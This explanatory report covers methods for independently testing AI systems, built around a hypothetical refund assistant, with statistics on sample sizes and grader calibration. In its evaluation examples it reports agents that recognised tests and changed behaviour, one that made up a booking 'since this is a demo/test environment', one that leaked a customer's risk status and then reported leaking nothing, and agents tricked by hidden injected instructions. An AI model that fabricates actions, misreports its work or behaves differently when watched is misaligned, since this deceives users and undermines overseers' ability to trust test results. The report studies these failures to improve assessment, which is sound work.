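A test environment should reproduce whatever affects the system's behaviour in use. Singapore AISI lists how users reach the system, its memory of earlier sessions, its tools and its filters. If the assessor of the refund assistant sends requests straight to the underlying model, the requests bypass the customer login and the content filter. If every test starts with an empty memory, the tests won't show how the assistant responds when a customer who was refused on Monday returns on Tuesday and says that a colleague approved the refund. If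 the simulated payment service always confirms at once, the tests won't show whether the assistant pays twice when the real service is slow.

The copy also has to be isolated, or the assistant may pay real refunds and write to real customers. The assessor can then restore the same orders and balances after each run, so one test doesn't affect the next. In practice, the assessor may not get a full copy. Ten of the pilot's testers used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. These testers could still work from outside the network if the application had a suitable interface or the deployer could share anonymised records. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment, a separate copy of its system for trying out changes.

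*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise on testing agents, run by an international network of AI safety institutes and government bodies. The European Commission took part, as did teams from eight countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Few public tasks were suitable for agents, so the participants adapted some from chatbot tests, turning questions like "how can I do this" into requests like "do this for me". They also wrote simulated tools for the agents to use.

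Many of the problems came from these tools. A simulated search of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, rejected a search format that the real site accepts. Agents often used that format, so the test could make a reasonable action look like a mistake. Some tasks hid malicious instructions in web pages or user profiles, but the agent copied the text without treating it as an instruction, so these tasks showed little about how it would resist a better attack. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, and an agent that fails partway through may never reach the point where it could leak anything.

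A separate part of the exercise tested hacking skills and ran into simpler errors. One task's instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, though a person could open it in an ordinary browser. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task can be completed and considering whether to exclude those that fail for technical reasons.

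Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation. The English results contained at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. One agent created a false identity as requested and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". A system that recognises a test may do things it would avoid in real use, or behave better than usual, and either would make the result a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment.

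The later Singapore–Korea test tried to fix some of these faults. Baek and colleagues connected the agents to widely used tool software, mostly running on local copies of services such as email and file storage. This let the institutes plant their own data, set dates to match the story and avoid irreversible actions. They used a real workspace for the messaging service Slack because it was hard to copy. They also left irrelevant and sensitive files in place, so the agents had to decide what to open and pass on. The agents now rarely recognised that they were being tested, but it still happened. When a flight-booking page would not open, one agent decided "since this is a demo/test environment" to make up a reservation and add it to the calendar.

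The two institutes shared the scenarios, models and scoring criteria but built their environments separately, which gives a rare measure of how much the environment can matter. Each model ran 60 times in each environment on the six scenarios Singapore designed. The strongest model met every criterion for correctness and safe data handling in 35 of its runs in Singapore's environment but only 21 in Korea's. Almost all of the difference was in correctness, as the model handled data without fault in 60 runs in one environment and 59 in the other. The other two models scored nearly the same in both environments. One had 10 and 9 fully successful runs, and the other had 14 and 16. Testing in either environment alone would have identified the best model, but the retailer, which cares about an exact failure rate, could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

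### Choosing and calibrating a grader

Fixed rules are the most consistent graders when a failure leaves a clear trace. To test the claim about payment cards, a short program can compare the card that received the money with the one that paid for the order. Judging whether the assistant explained a refusal fairly takes interpretation, so it needs a person or a model. Singapore AISI considers human experts the most reliable graders but too slow for large tests. Model graders are faster and more flexible, but they may give different scores to the same answer and may share the biases of the system under test. People graded or reviewed outputs in 13 or 14 of the 17 pilot cases, as did models, and most cases used both.

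Any grader should examine what the system did and not rely on the system's own account. In one of Baek and colleagues' scenarios, a customer wanted a refund for faulty headphones, and the shop's records marked the customer as a critical risk. The agent correctly reasoned that it must not reveal this, but then told the customer about the risk level, the watchlist and the notes on past refunds, and reported that it had revealed none of them. Another agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached when it wasn't, and the model grader caught this error by looking at the instruction that had sent the email.

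Calibration means comparing a grader's verdicts with those of experts and correcting the grader where they differ without good reason. For the refund assistant, it could go like this:

1. The retailer's refund specialists grade a sample of conversations without seeing the model's verdicts, and give a reason for each of their own.
2. The assessor compares the two sets and reads every disagreement.
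3. Together they rewrite any instruction that the model misunderstood or that the specialists themselves read in different ways.
4. They repeat the comparison on fresh conversations, since a grader adjusted to fit the old sample will naturally do well on it.

The sample must contain enough failures. If 4 of 200 conversations include a wrong refund, a grader that passes everything will still agree with the experts 98% of the time. The assessor should therefore count separately how many real failures the grader missed and how many good conversations it failed. The assessor will also need both counts later to correct the measured failure rate.

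How well model graders agree with human graders depends heavily on the judgement required. In Seah and colleagues' exercise, one model grader disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient. One identified that an agent had begun a harmful task but still classed the result as an outright refusal. Graders also classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

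Baek and colleagues had much better results. They gave each task 5 to 15 narrow yes-or-no questions. For instance, they asked whether an email disclosed an API key (a code that gives access to a service) rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the model grader on 99.3% of the answers from Singapore's environment and 95.6% of those from Korea's. The narrow questions probably explain part of the improvement, but the models, tasks and languages also differed, so the comparison can't show how much.

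When a run has to pass every question, even 99.3% agreement on individual answers is less reassuring. In Singapore's sample, the grader and the human reviewers disagreed on three of 408 answers. Each disagreement was in a different run, so the grader and reviewers fully agreed on only 91.7% of runs.

A grader needs an option besides pass and fail. In one test, an agent was supposed to summarise reports of software problems and remove any sensitive data. It read only the titles, so it never accessed the sensitive data. The model grader rated this as safe and described it as an effective protection, while the human reviewer thought the question did not apply because the agent had never faced the risk. Baek and colleagues excluded such questions from the safety score and reported how often they arose. They made up 19.1% of all safety questions for the weakest model in Korea's runs of its own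 scenarios. Counting them as passes would have made the model's frequent failure to finish its work look like caution.

Experts are not a perfect standard either. Human graders in the international exercise disagreed over whether it was acceptable to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. When specialists can't agree on such a case, the claim needs clarifying, and calibration won't help. In a guest article for the pilot's report, Leigh Bates of the accounting firm PwC also warns of bias when the grader and the system under test come from the same family of models, though PwC had not observed this in its own tests. Using a grader from a different family is still a sensible and cheap precaution.

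### Trials with people and in use

Simulated customers can't show how real people will react to an answer. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore combines laboratory tests with trials by people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The applications had to discuss a television series without spoilers, plan meals around dietary needs, or plan a trip. These tasks were harmless substitutes for more serious problems. For example, spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, and invented landmarks stood in for any confident falsehood.

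Each application went through three kinds of test. In model testing, testers used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, either by releasing forbidden information or by holding back information it should have given. In field testing, people used the application for the assigned purpose until they felt they had what they needed, then answered questions about how accurate it seemed and whether, for example, they would cook the meal. Trained annotators also judged the conversations.

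NIST (2025) published example scores for three combinations of application and task, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application and task | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: planning a trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: avoiding spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: planning a meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The applications had different tasks, so they can't be compared with one another, but each got its worst score from a different kind of test. Application B looked riskier with ordinary users than with people trying to break it, which a test without field users would have missed. Its field testers also rated it worse than the annotators did (5.00 against 3.58), while the annotators rated the trip planner worse than its field testers did (3.06 against 1.67). Users may know better than an annotator whether an answer spoiled a series for them, but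 they may not notice that a bus route is wrong until they try to use it.

The pilot has clear limits. It had only eight fixed prompts for meals and three for television, so one awkward question could change a score considerably. The staff decided after the tests which questions would count towards the final measure, though NIST says this could become part of the design in future. The field testers worked in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions". They had been asked to imagine a need, so a bad answer had no real consequences for them.

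In ARIA, human annotators recorded 185 violations of the applications' rules and 445 cases without one, and could not tell in another 111. The calibrated results contained 49 violations and 218 cases without one. Violations thus fell from 29% to 18% of the definite answers. The calibrated set is smaller, so the annotators may not have changed their minds in every case, but the difference is large enough to justify calibrating people as well as models.

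Singapore has run trials closer to actual services. *Making AI Assurance Work In The Real World* (AI Verify Foundation, 2026) describes an event where participants in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox presented tests of a recruitment application, a supermarket group's public chatbot, agents for a property company, and an assistant that had to handle Thai, English and a mixture of the two. It gives no results, so the Singapore–Korea exercise is a better source on how often agents fail.

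Another sandbox brought together Google and three Singapore government agencies. Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) reports on about four months of trials, beginning in August 2025, of agents that operate a computer through its screen as a person would. In one trial, staff planted inactive pages, filler text and wrong addresses in government websites, and an agent checking the sites identified these faults correctly. Planting faults is a simple way to test such an agent because the right answers are known in advance. A full assessment would also need the number of false alarms, which the agency's summary does not give.

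In the other trials, agents tested the safety of chatbots in various languages and guided people through applications for social assistance. The agency found the chatbot testing reliable but "not entirely error free", and the guidance promising. Its summary gives no error rates for either, so a deployer can't tell how often an agent would pass an unsafe chatbot or mislead an applicant. The agency also reports that agents could be tricked by instructions hidden in the material they read, and suggests that agents that read the screen from screenshots may need other methods as well when a page is dense and accuracy matters.

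The agency recommends moving from controlled tests to real use in small steps, with human approval before the riskier actions. If the retailer followed this advice, its staff might review every refund before it was issued during the first month. That would limit the losses, and each decision they confirmed or corrected would give the assessor a real request with an expert's answer. Most participants in the pilot had struggled to find such examples.

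## How many test cases are needed, and what a result shows

Most testers in the Singapore pilot ran a few hundred cases. Suppose the retailer's assessor runs 300 ordinary conversations with the refund assistant and finds no wrong refund. An assistant that pays a wrong refund in 1 conversation in 200 would still produce that result 22% of the time. At 50,000 conversations a month, it would pay 250 wrong refunds, five times the retailer's limit.

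### Tests without a failure

If the assistant fails in a share p of conversations, it gets through one conversation with probability 1 − p, and through n independent ones with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to the desired confidence C and solving for n gives the number of cases:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.99% confidence |
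|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 9,206 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |

Here 95% confidence means that an assistant with exactly the stated failure rate would pass every case only 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a passing assistant has a 95% chance of having a lower failure rate, since that chance also depends on how likely a lower rate seemed before the test.

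For 95% confidence, n is about 3/p, because the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. If n cases produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If the refund assistant handles 300 test conversations without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 500 bad conversations a month. To support the claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 conversations, the assessor needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

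IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults. But even 200 cases with no failures show only that the failure rate is likely below about 1.5%, which is 15 times the retailer's limit.

A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. An assistant that fails in 1 conversation in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. The retailer may prefer a larger test that allows a few failures. Supporting the same claim takes about 4,750 conversations if one failure is allowed, and about 6,300 if two are. The assessor has to choose the size in advance. If the assessor plans for 3,000 conversations, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,750, an assistant that fails in exactly 1 conversation in 1,000 has two chances to pass, and its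 chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

By the same formula, catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts per risk category. Safeer Mohiuddin's guest article in AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot mistakenly puts the number at about 10,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing the failure at least once is only 63%, and Kaur gives the matching 36.8% chance of missing it. Mohiuddin's figure may come from dividing 1 by 0.0001, which gives the number of prompts that produce one failure on average. IMDA repeats the figure in a footnote to the starter kit, so other testers may well rely on it. The correct number strengthens Mohiuddin's argument that brute-force testing for rare failures is impractical.

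Kaur also shows that a test with no failures provides much less evidence about rarer failures. Consider a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the model passes on every prompt, the odds that it fails 1 time in 100 rather than 1 time in 200 fall about 14-fold. The odds that it fails 1 time in 1,000 rather than 1 time in 2,000 fall by less than a quarter. Developers therefore need other evidence for rare and severe failures, such as a control that makes the failure impossible, as the retailer's $200 limit does.

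### Pass rates and comparisons

Most tests find some failures. Suppose the assistant answers acceptably in 285 of 300 cases, a pass rate of 95%. The usual 95% confidence interval is the pass rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 300), which gives 92.5% to 97.5%. The Wilson method, which works better near 0% and 100%, gives 91.9% to 96.9%. The true rate is probably between 92% and 97%.

This matters when the threshold lies inside the interval. IMDA describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore government agencies with a default threshold of 95% safe responses. An application that scores exactly 95% on 300 cases meets the threshold, but its true rate could easily be 93%. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 95%, it would have to fail no more than 8 of the 300. Halving an interval takes roughly four times as many cases. Litmus offers 1,600 prompts, and a score of 95%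 across all of them would narrow the interval to about 94% to 96%.

Official guidance increasingly asks for such intervals. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide for public comment in January 2026. According to Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalizing a result beyond the scope of its test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators choosing the number of cases to weigh cost against statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real difference.

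Comparisons need particularly large tests. While 299 cases without a failure can rule out a failure rate of 1%, Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of telling a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The retailer is making such a comparison when it claims that the assistant refuses valid refunds no more often than its human agents. This comparison is easier because the assistant and the agents handle the same requests, so the assessor can check their decisions against each other case by case.

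### Similar cases count for less

All these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 300 conversations consist of 30 scenarios with 10 variants each. An assistant that misunderstands the policy on opened headphones will probably fail most variants of that scenario, so the tenth variant adds little information to the first nine.

The standard correction divides the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of variants per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always pass or fail together. With 10 variants per scenario and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 conversations give about as much information as 55 independent ones. If all 300 pass, the correction raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to above 5%. Kaur warns that this is only an approximation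 and recommends modeling the correlation directly with a beta-binomial model. In this example, that model gives an upper bound of about 3.4%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

Adding variants of the same requests soon stops helping. If a language model turns the refund specialists' 40 requests into 2,000, with the same correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 give only about as much information as 78 independent cases. No number of variants can raise that above 80. The specialists would do better to write more requests. The assessor can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so they have to take it from an earlier test with failures or assume a cautious value.

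Failures tend to cluster. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test in which each model answered each prompt three times. In 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, no answer failed. A small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures, and in several of them all three answers failed.

What a result shows also depends on what the tester counts as a case. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and 4 of the prompts produced at least one harmful response. The published figures support an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response. They aren't enough to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

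*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar difficulties in results from three developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counted tasks, each attempted 30 times, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used directly as n in the formula. A "0%" reported without counts is even less informative, because it could be rounded down from 4 failures in 1,000.

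How much the choice of scenarios matters depends on what the retailer wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeated runs can measure the assistant's performance on 30 given scenarios very precisely. But the retailer also cares about requests outside those scenarios, so it needs the interval for the wider population, which is wider because it includes the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. Among the 22 models in NIST's analysis, some pairs differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

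NIST also demonstrates a statistical method, the generalised linear mixed model, that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions, one about data tables and the other about logical fallacies. The models answered a given table question more consistently than a given fallacy question, but their scores varied more from one table question to the next. A tester with a limited budget would therefore gain more from adding new questions in the table set, and from repeating the same questions in the fallacy set.

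### Reweighting to real use

Testers often include more difficult cases than customers would bring, because difficult cases reveal more faults. The raw failure rate then no longer describes real use. Suppose the assessor runs 100 conversations of each of three types and counts the wrong refunds:

| Type of conversation | Failures in 100 | Share of real use | Contribution to the real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
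| Parcel tracking | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Routine refund | 2 | 8% | 0.16% |
| Disputed refund | 10 | 2% | 0.20% |

The raw failure rate is 12 in 300, or 4%. Weighted by real use, it is 0.36%, or about 180 failed conversations a month, which is still more than three times what the retailer allows.

The greatest uncertainty is in the row with no failures. By the rule of three, 100 tracking conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. Tracking conversations make up 90% of real use, so they could add up to 2.7 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The assessor could run thousands more, but it may be easier to check whether the software can pay a refund when the customer hasn't requested one. If it can't, only the refund conversations need testing. They make up a tenth of the total, so a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 conversations becomes 1 in 100 refund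 requests. About 300 refund requests without a failure, in realistic proportions, will support that limit.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Now suppose a model grades 1,000 of the assistant's conversations and marks 8% as failures. Calibration against the refund specialists has shown that the grader catches 80% of real failures (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of good conversations (its specificity). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

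true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. As a check, the grader catches 32 of the 40 real failures and wrongly fails 48 of the 960 good conversations, which adds up to the 80 failures it reported. Most of those 80 are false alarms. With this grader, the raw figure is too high when the true failure rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%.

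The corrected figure can be very uncertain, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If the specialists calibrated the grader on 100 real failures and 100 good conversations, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from 0% to about 9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so calibrating on 1,000 good conversations instead of 100 narrows the interval to about 1% to 7%. But if the specialists spent the same effort grading 1,100 randomly chosen conversations themselves and found 44 failures, the interval would be about 3% to 5% without a model grader. Lee and colleagues likewise find that a corrected model grader gives more reliable estimates than human grading alone only under certain conditions.

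*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable with a weak grader, because its denominator approaches zero as sensitivity plus specificity approaches 1. It also warns against using one calibration for two models that the grader judges with different accuracy. To compare the assistant with human agents, the assessor should therefore calibrate the grader separately on each.

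The correction is almost useless for the limit of 1 in 1,000, because a specificity of 95% would produce about 50 false alarms for every real failure. The specialists can instead read every conversation the grader marks as a failure. This removes the false alarms but does not find the failures the grader missed, so at a sensitivity of 80% the assessor needs about 3,750 conversations without a confirmed failure, rather than 3,000. A fixed rule that compares each payment with the returns policy would be better still, wherever the policy is clear enough to program.

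### What a larger sample cannot mend

Reweighting works only for kinds of conversation that the test includes. If customers will send photographs of damaged goods but the test contains only text, it can't put an upper limit on the failure rate with photographs, however many text conversations the system handles without failing. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

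The formula also assumes a fixed failure rate, but attackers learn from each attempt. A fraudster who finds one wording that sends a refund to the wrong card will use it again and share it. For the same reason, Kaur counts a hundred attacks by one expert, each based on the last, as a single trial. For another trial, a different person would have to start from scratch.

The value of an unsuccessful attack depends on how well the attackers can distinguish vulnerable systems from acceptable ones. Kaur gives an invented example in which an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is vulnerable fall by a factor of nine. If it instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure would reduce those odds by a factor of only 1.5. The assessor can estimate the success rate against vulnerable systems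 by attacking a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant. If the attackers can't get even the weakened copy to send a refund to the wrong card, their failure against the real assistant is little evidence that it is acceptable.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as some agents did in the exercises by the AI safety institutes. If it follows one policy whenever it suspects a test, adding another 3,000 conversations to the first 3,000 would mostly measure that policy again. The deliberately weakened copy may not reveal the problem either, because it may not hide its faults in the way the real system does. The retailer's staff will review every refund in the first month, so the retailer can compare the test with real use. If they find wrong refunds much more often than the assessor did, the test was misleading, whether because the model recognised it or because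 the cases were poorly chosen.

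## Dividing the work between developer and assessor without losing independence

The retailer's refund specialists helped write the test requests and calibrate the grader. Both jobs give the party under test some influence over the result. The two sides can limit that influence by settling each decision separately: what to test, how to test it, who runs the test, who grades it, what the results mean and what to do about them.

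### Who decides what

The deployer and the assessor should set the scope together. The deployer may overlook harm to other people, while an assessor working alone might spend a week testing for offensive remarks and never learn that the payment service is slow. Both should be able to add risks, and both should have to give a written reason for every risk they drop.

Letting the assessor choose the test method is safer. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of checking ones the company has already picked, and that the company should not be able to watch the tests and prepare for them. If the retailer chose the requests, it might well pick the ones its staff had used while writing the assistant's instructions, and the assistant would do well on them. The retailer still has to explain its policy and confirm the right answers, but it can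 do this on a sample of the requests without seeing the rest.

Either side can run the test. If the retailer does, the assessor has to trust that it ran every request once, on the version that will go live, and kept every result. Staff who rerun failed conversations because they think a slow server was to blame will get better figures without meaning to cheat. An assessor who runs the test avoids this problem but needs a working copy of the system and help maintaining it. As a compromise, the retailer could run requests that it first sees on the day of the test, while the test environment sends complete logs straight to the assessor.

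Grading can decide the outcome of a test. If a test of 3,000 conversations allows no failures, a single wrong refund means the assistant fails, so anyone who can reclassify that refund as a goodwill gesture can make it pass. The retailer's refund specialists are the best qualified to judge, and they can do the grading provided the assessor picks the conversations and reports the result both with and without any case still in dispute.

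When interpreting the results, the assessor can say whether they support the claim of fewer than 1 wrong refund in 1,000 ordinary conversations. The retailer decides whether that rate is good enough for a launch, since it is responsible for the service. If the retailer also writes the assessor's conclusion, it may well drop the qualifier "ordinary conversations". *Frontier AI Auditing* would give companies a set opportunity to correct factual errors but no influence over the conclusions.

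If the assessor also designed the repair, it would be judging its own work at the next test. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that audit firms keep such consulting strictly apart from their audits. The assessor can describe the fault and what a repair must achieve, leave the design to the retailer, and retest with new requests.

### What developers ask assessors to do

In practice, frontier developers hand over some of these decisions and keep others. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes three functions an assessor can serve. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's work by repeating some of its tests, reviewing its methods, or checking its argument from the evidence to the safety conclusion. In robustness assessment, the assessor uses its own methods or attacks the safeguards. In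 supplementation, the assessor contributes expertise or staff to the developer's internal assessment.

OpenAI sorts its work with outsiders into three forms that roughly match these functions. The first is independent evaluation, a kind of robustness assessment. Outside laboratories used their own methods to test GPT-5 in areas including long autonomous tasks, scheming, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. METR measured the length of the tasks the model could complete, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its own test of practical virology. The assessor controls the method and the grading, but the developer still decides which version to supply and when.

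In the second form, the assessor reviews the developer's method, which counts as confirmation. Outsiders did this for OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible through further training. Over several weeks, they received the results and details of the training and returned recommendations. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can see where the two sides disagreed. OpenAI made every decision up to the interpretation of the results.

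The third form is probing by subject experts, which is closest to supplementation. OpenAI invited biology specialists to try their own scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answer any request, even a harmful one. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert and how much it would help a novice. They chose realistic scenarios that a fixed test might have missed, but their scores for novices were guesses at what a beginner could do with the answers. OpenAI then combined the scores with its other evidence.

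Reviewing a developer's methods, repeating its tests and testing with the assessor's own methods may all be announced as "external testing", but they support different conclusions. As the Frontier Model Forum notes, a method review can reveal that a hacking test measures puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out real attacks, but it can't catch an error that appears only when someone runs the test. Repeating the test may catch that error but keeps any flaw in the design. An assessor that uses its own methods avoids that flaw, although the quality of those methods also varies. If the retailer's assessor had only read the test plan, it could have called the plan sound but could not have said that the assistant had passed.

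### Model access, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate three things an assessor needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Might suit |
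|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers before release, including the model's written reasoning and versions without refusals or filters | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal results | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Further training on the assessor's own data, and the probabilities behind each output | Internal test methods, tool configurations and settings in use | 20 business days or more | A significant jump in capability |
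| AL3 | Full view of the model's internal workings | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days | A release decision that depends on the results |

The output probabilities in the second level show why deeper access helps. If a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, an assessor who can only ask questions needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An assessor who can see the probabilities may be able to read that rate from a single attempt, if the model writes no reasoning first. But the probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design that the company wants to keep secret.

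Some external assessors get no time with a model before release, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, external assessors had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That was too short to meet the time requirement of even the lowest level. In one to three weeks, an assessor can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed for technical reasons. A longer review ties up the developer's staff and may delay the release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the assessor ends up testing the wrong version.

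One kind of access can't fully replace another. An assessor with only four days to read a thick file of internal reports will get little use from it. A hidden trigger planted during training may be almost impossible to find from the outside, even with the complete training data. Charnock and colleagues based the access levels on published accounts, so some private arrangements may give assessors more access. They also acknowledge that people can disagree about what the European code requires.

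Their levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities. For the refund assistant, the assessor has little need to see the model's internal workings, which the retailer probably couldn't show anyway. Time matters just as much, though, because the refund specialists can't check 3,000 conversations the evening before launch.

### How sure the assessor can be

Access determines what an assessor can look at, but an assessor with generous access may still have to take much on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that express how much confidence a conclusion deserves:

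| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What the assessor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months testing one system from outside, with some documents and interviews | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Most of what the company states |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the model's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff | The assessor repeated the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
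| AAL-3, high | Several years of full access and continuous monitoring | No training run above an agreed size went undisclosed | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, including tests of the hardware and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | That nobody has invented a wholly new way around the checks |

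The first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to find fraud. At the first level, the retailer's assessor would test the copy it received and accept the retailer's word that the same version will go live. At the second, the assessor would verify that the versions match and compare a sample of the retailer's earlier test results with its own results. Assessors who work inside a frontier company, as some began to do in 2026, are better placed to make second-level checks than those who only query a model from outside.

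*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 only the first was ready. The paper forecast that the second would become feasible by the middle of the year, and the third and fourth possibly during 2027, given heavy investment. Its cost estimates, described there as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third or fourth. Even the lowest figure is far too high for an assistant that may lose $10,000 a month in wrong refunds. A smaller deployer can still use the question in the last column and ask its assessor to list what the assessor did not verify.

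### Assessing how people built the system

From the second level upwards, the assessor has to examine how an organisation works as well as what its model does. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes a four-part method for doing this, developed at Carnegie Mellon University. A responsibility matrix shows what each group, from senior managers to the people affected, should do at each stage of a system's life. An interview protocol contains questions for each group. A maturity matrix rates both the process and the outcome at every stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The last part is a template for the report, which gives the whole system one of four grades.

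The lowest grade means that the assessor had too little access to judge. A company that withholds its records therefore receives a poor grade instead of a report that doesn't mention the missing information.

The researchers tried the method on two systems, each in an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first was a tool that tagged business documents at a private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The firm had already shut the project down. A manager attributed the project to the business's eagerness to show that it was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the idea was technically feasible. Nobody had adequately consulted the intended users, and a designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

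The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still being tested. One of the seven people interviewed was a user who wanted concrete information on the tool's effects and had no way to get it. Three successive teams had worked on the system, and some knowledge was lost when they left. An assessor who measured only the accuracy of either tool could have missed all of these problems. Involving an assessor before anyone built the tagging tool might have saved the firm the expense.

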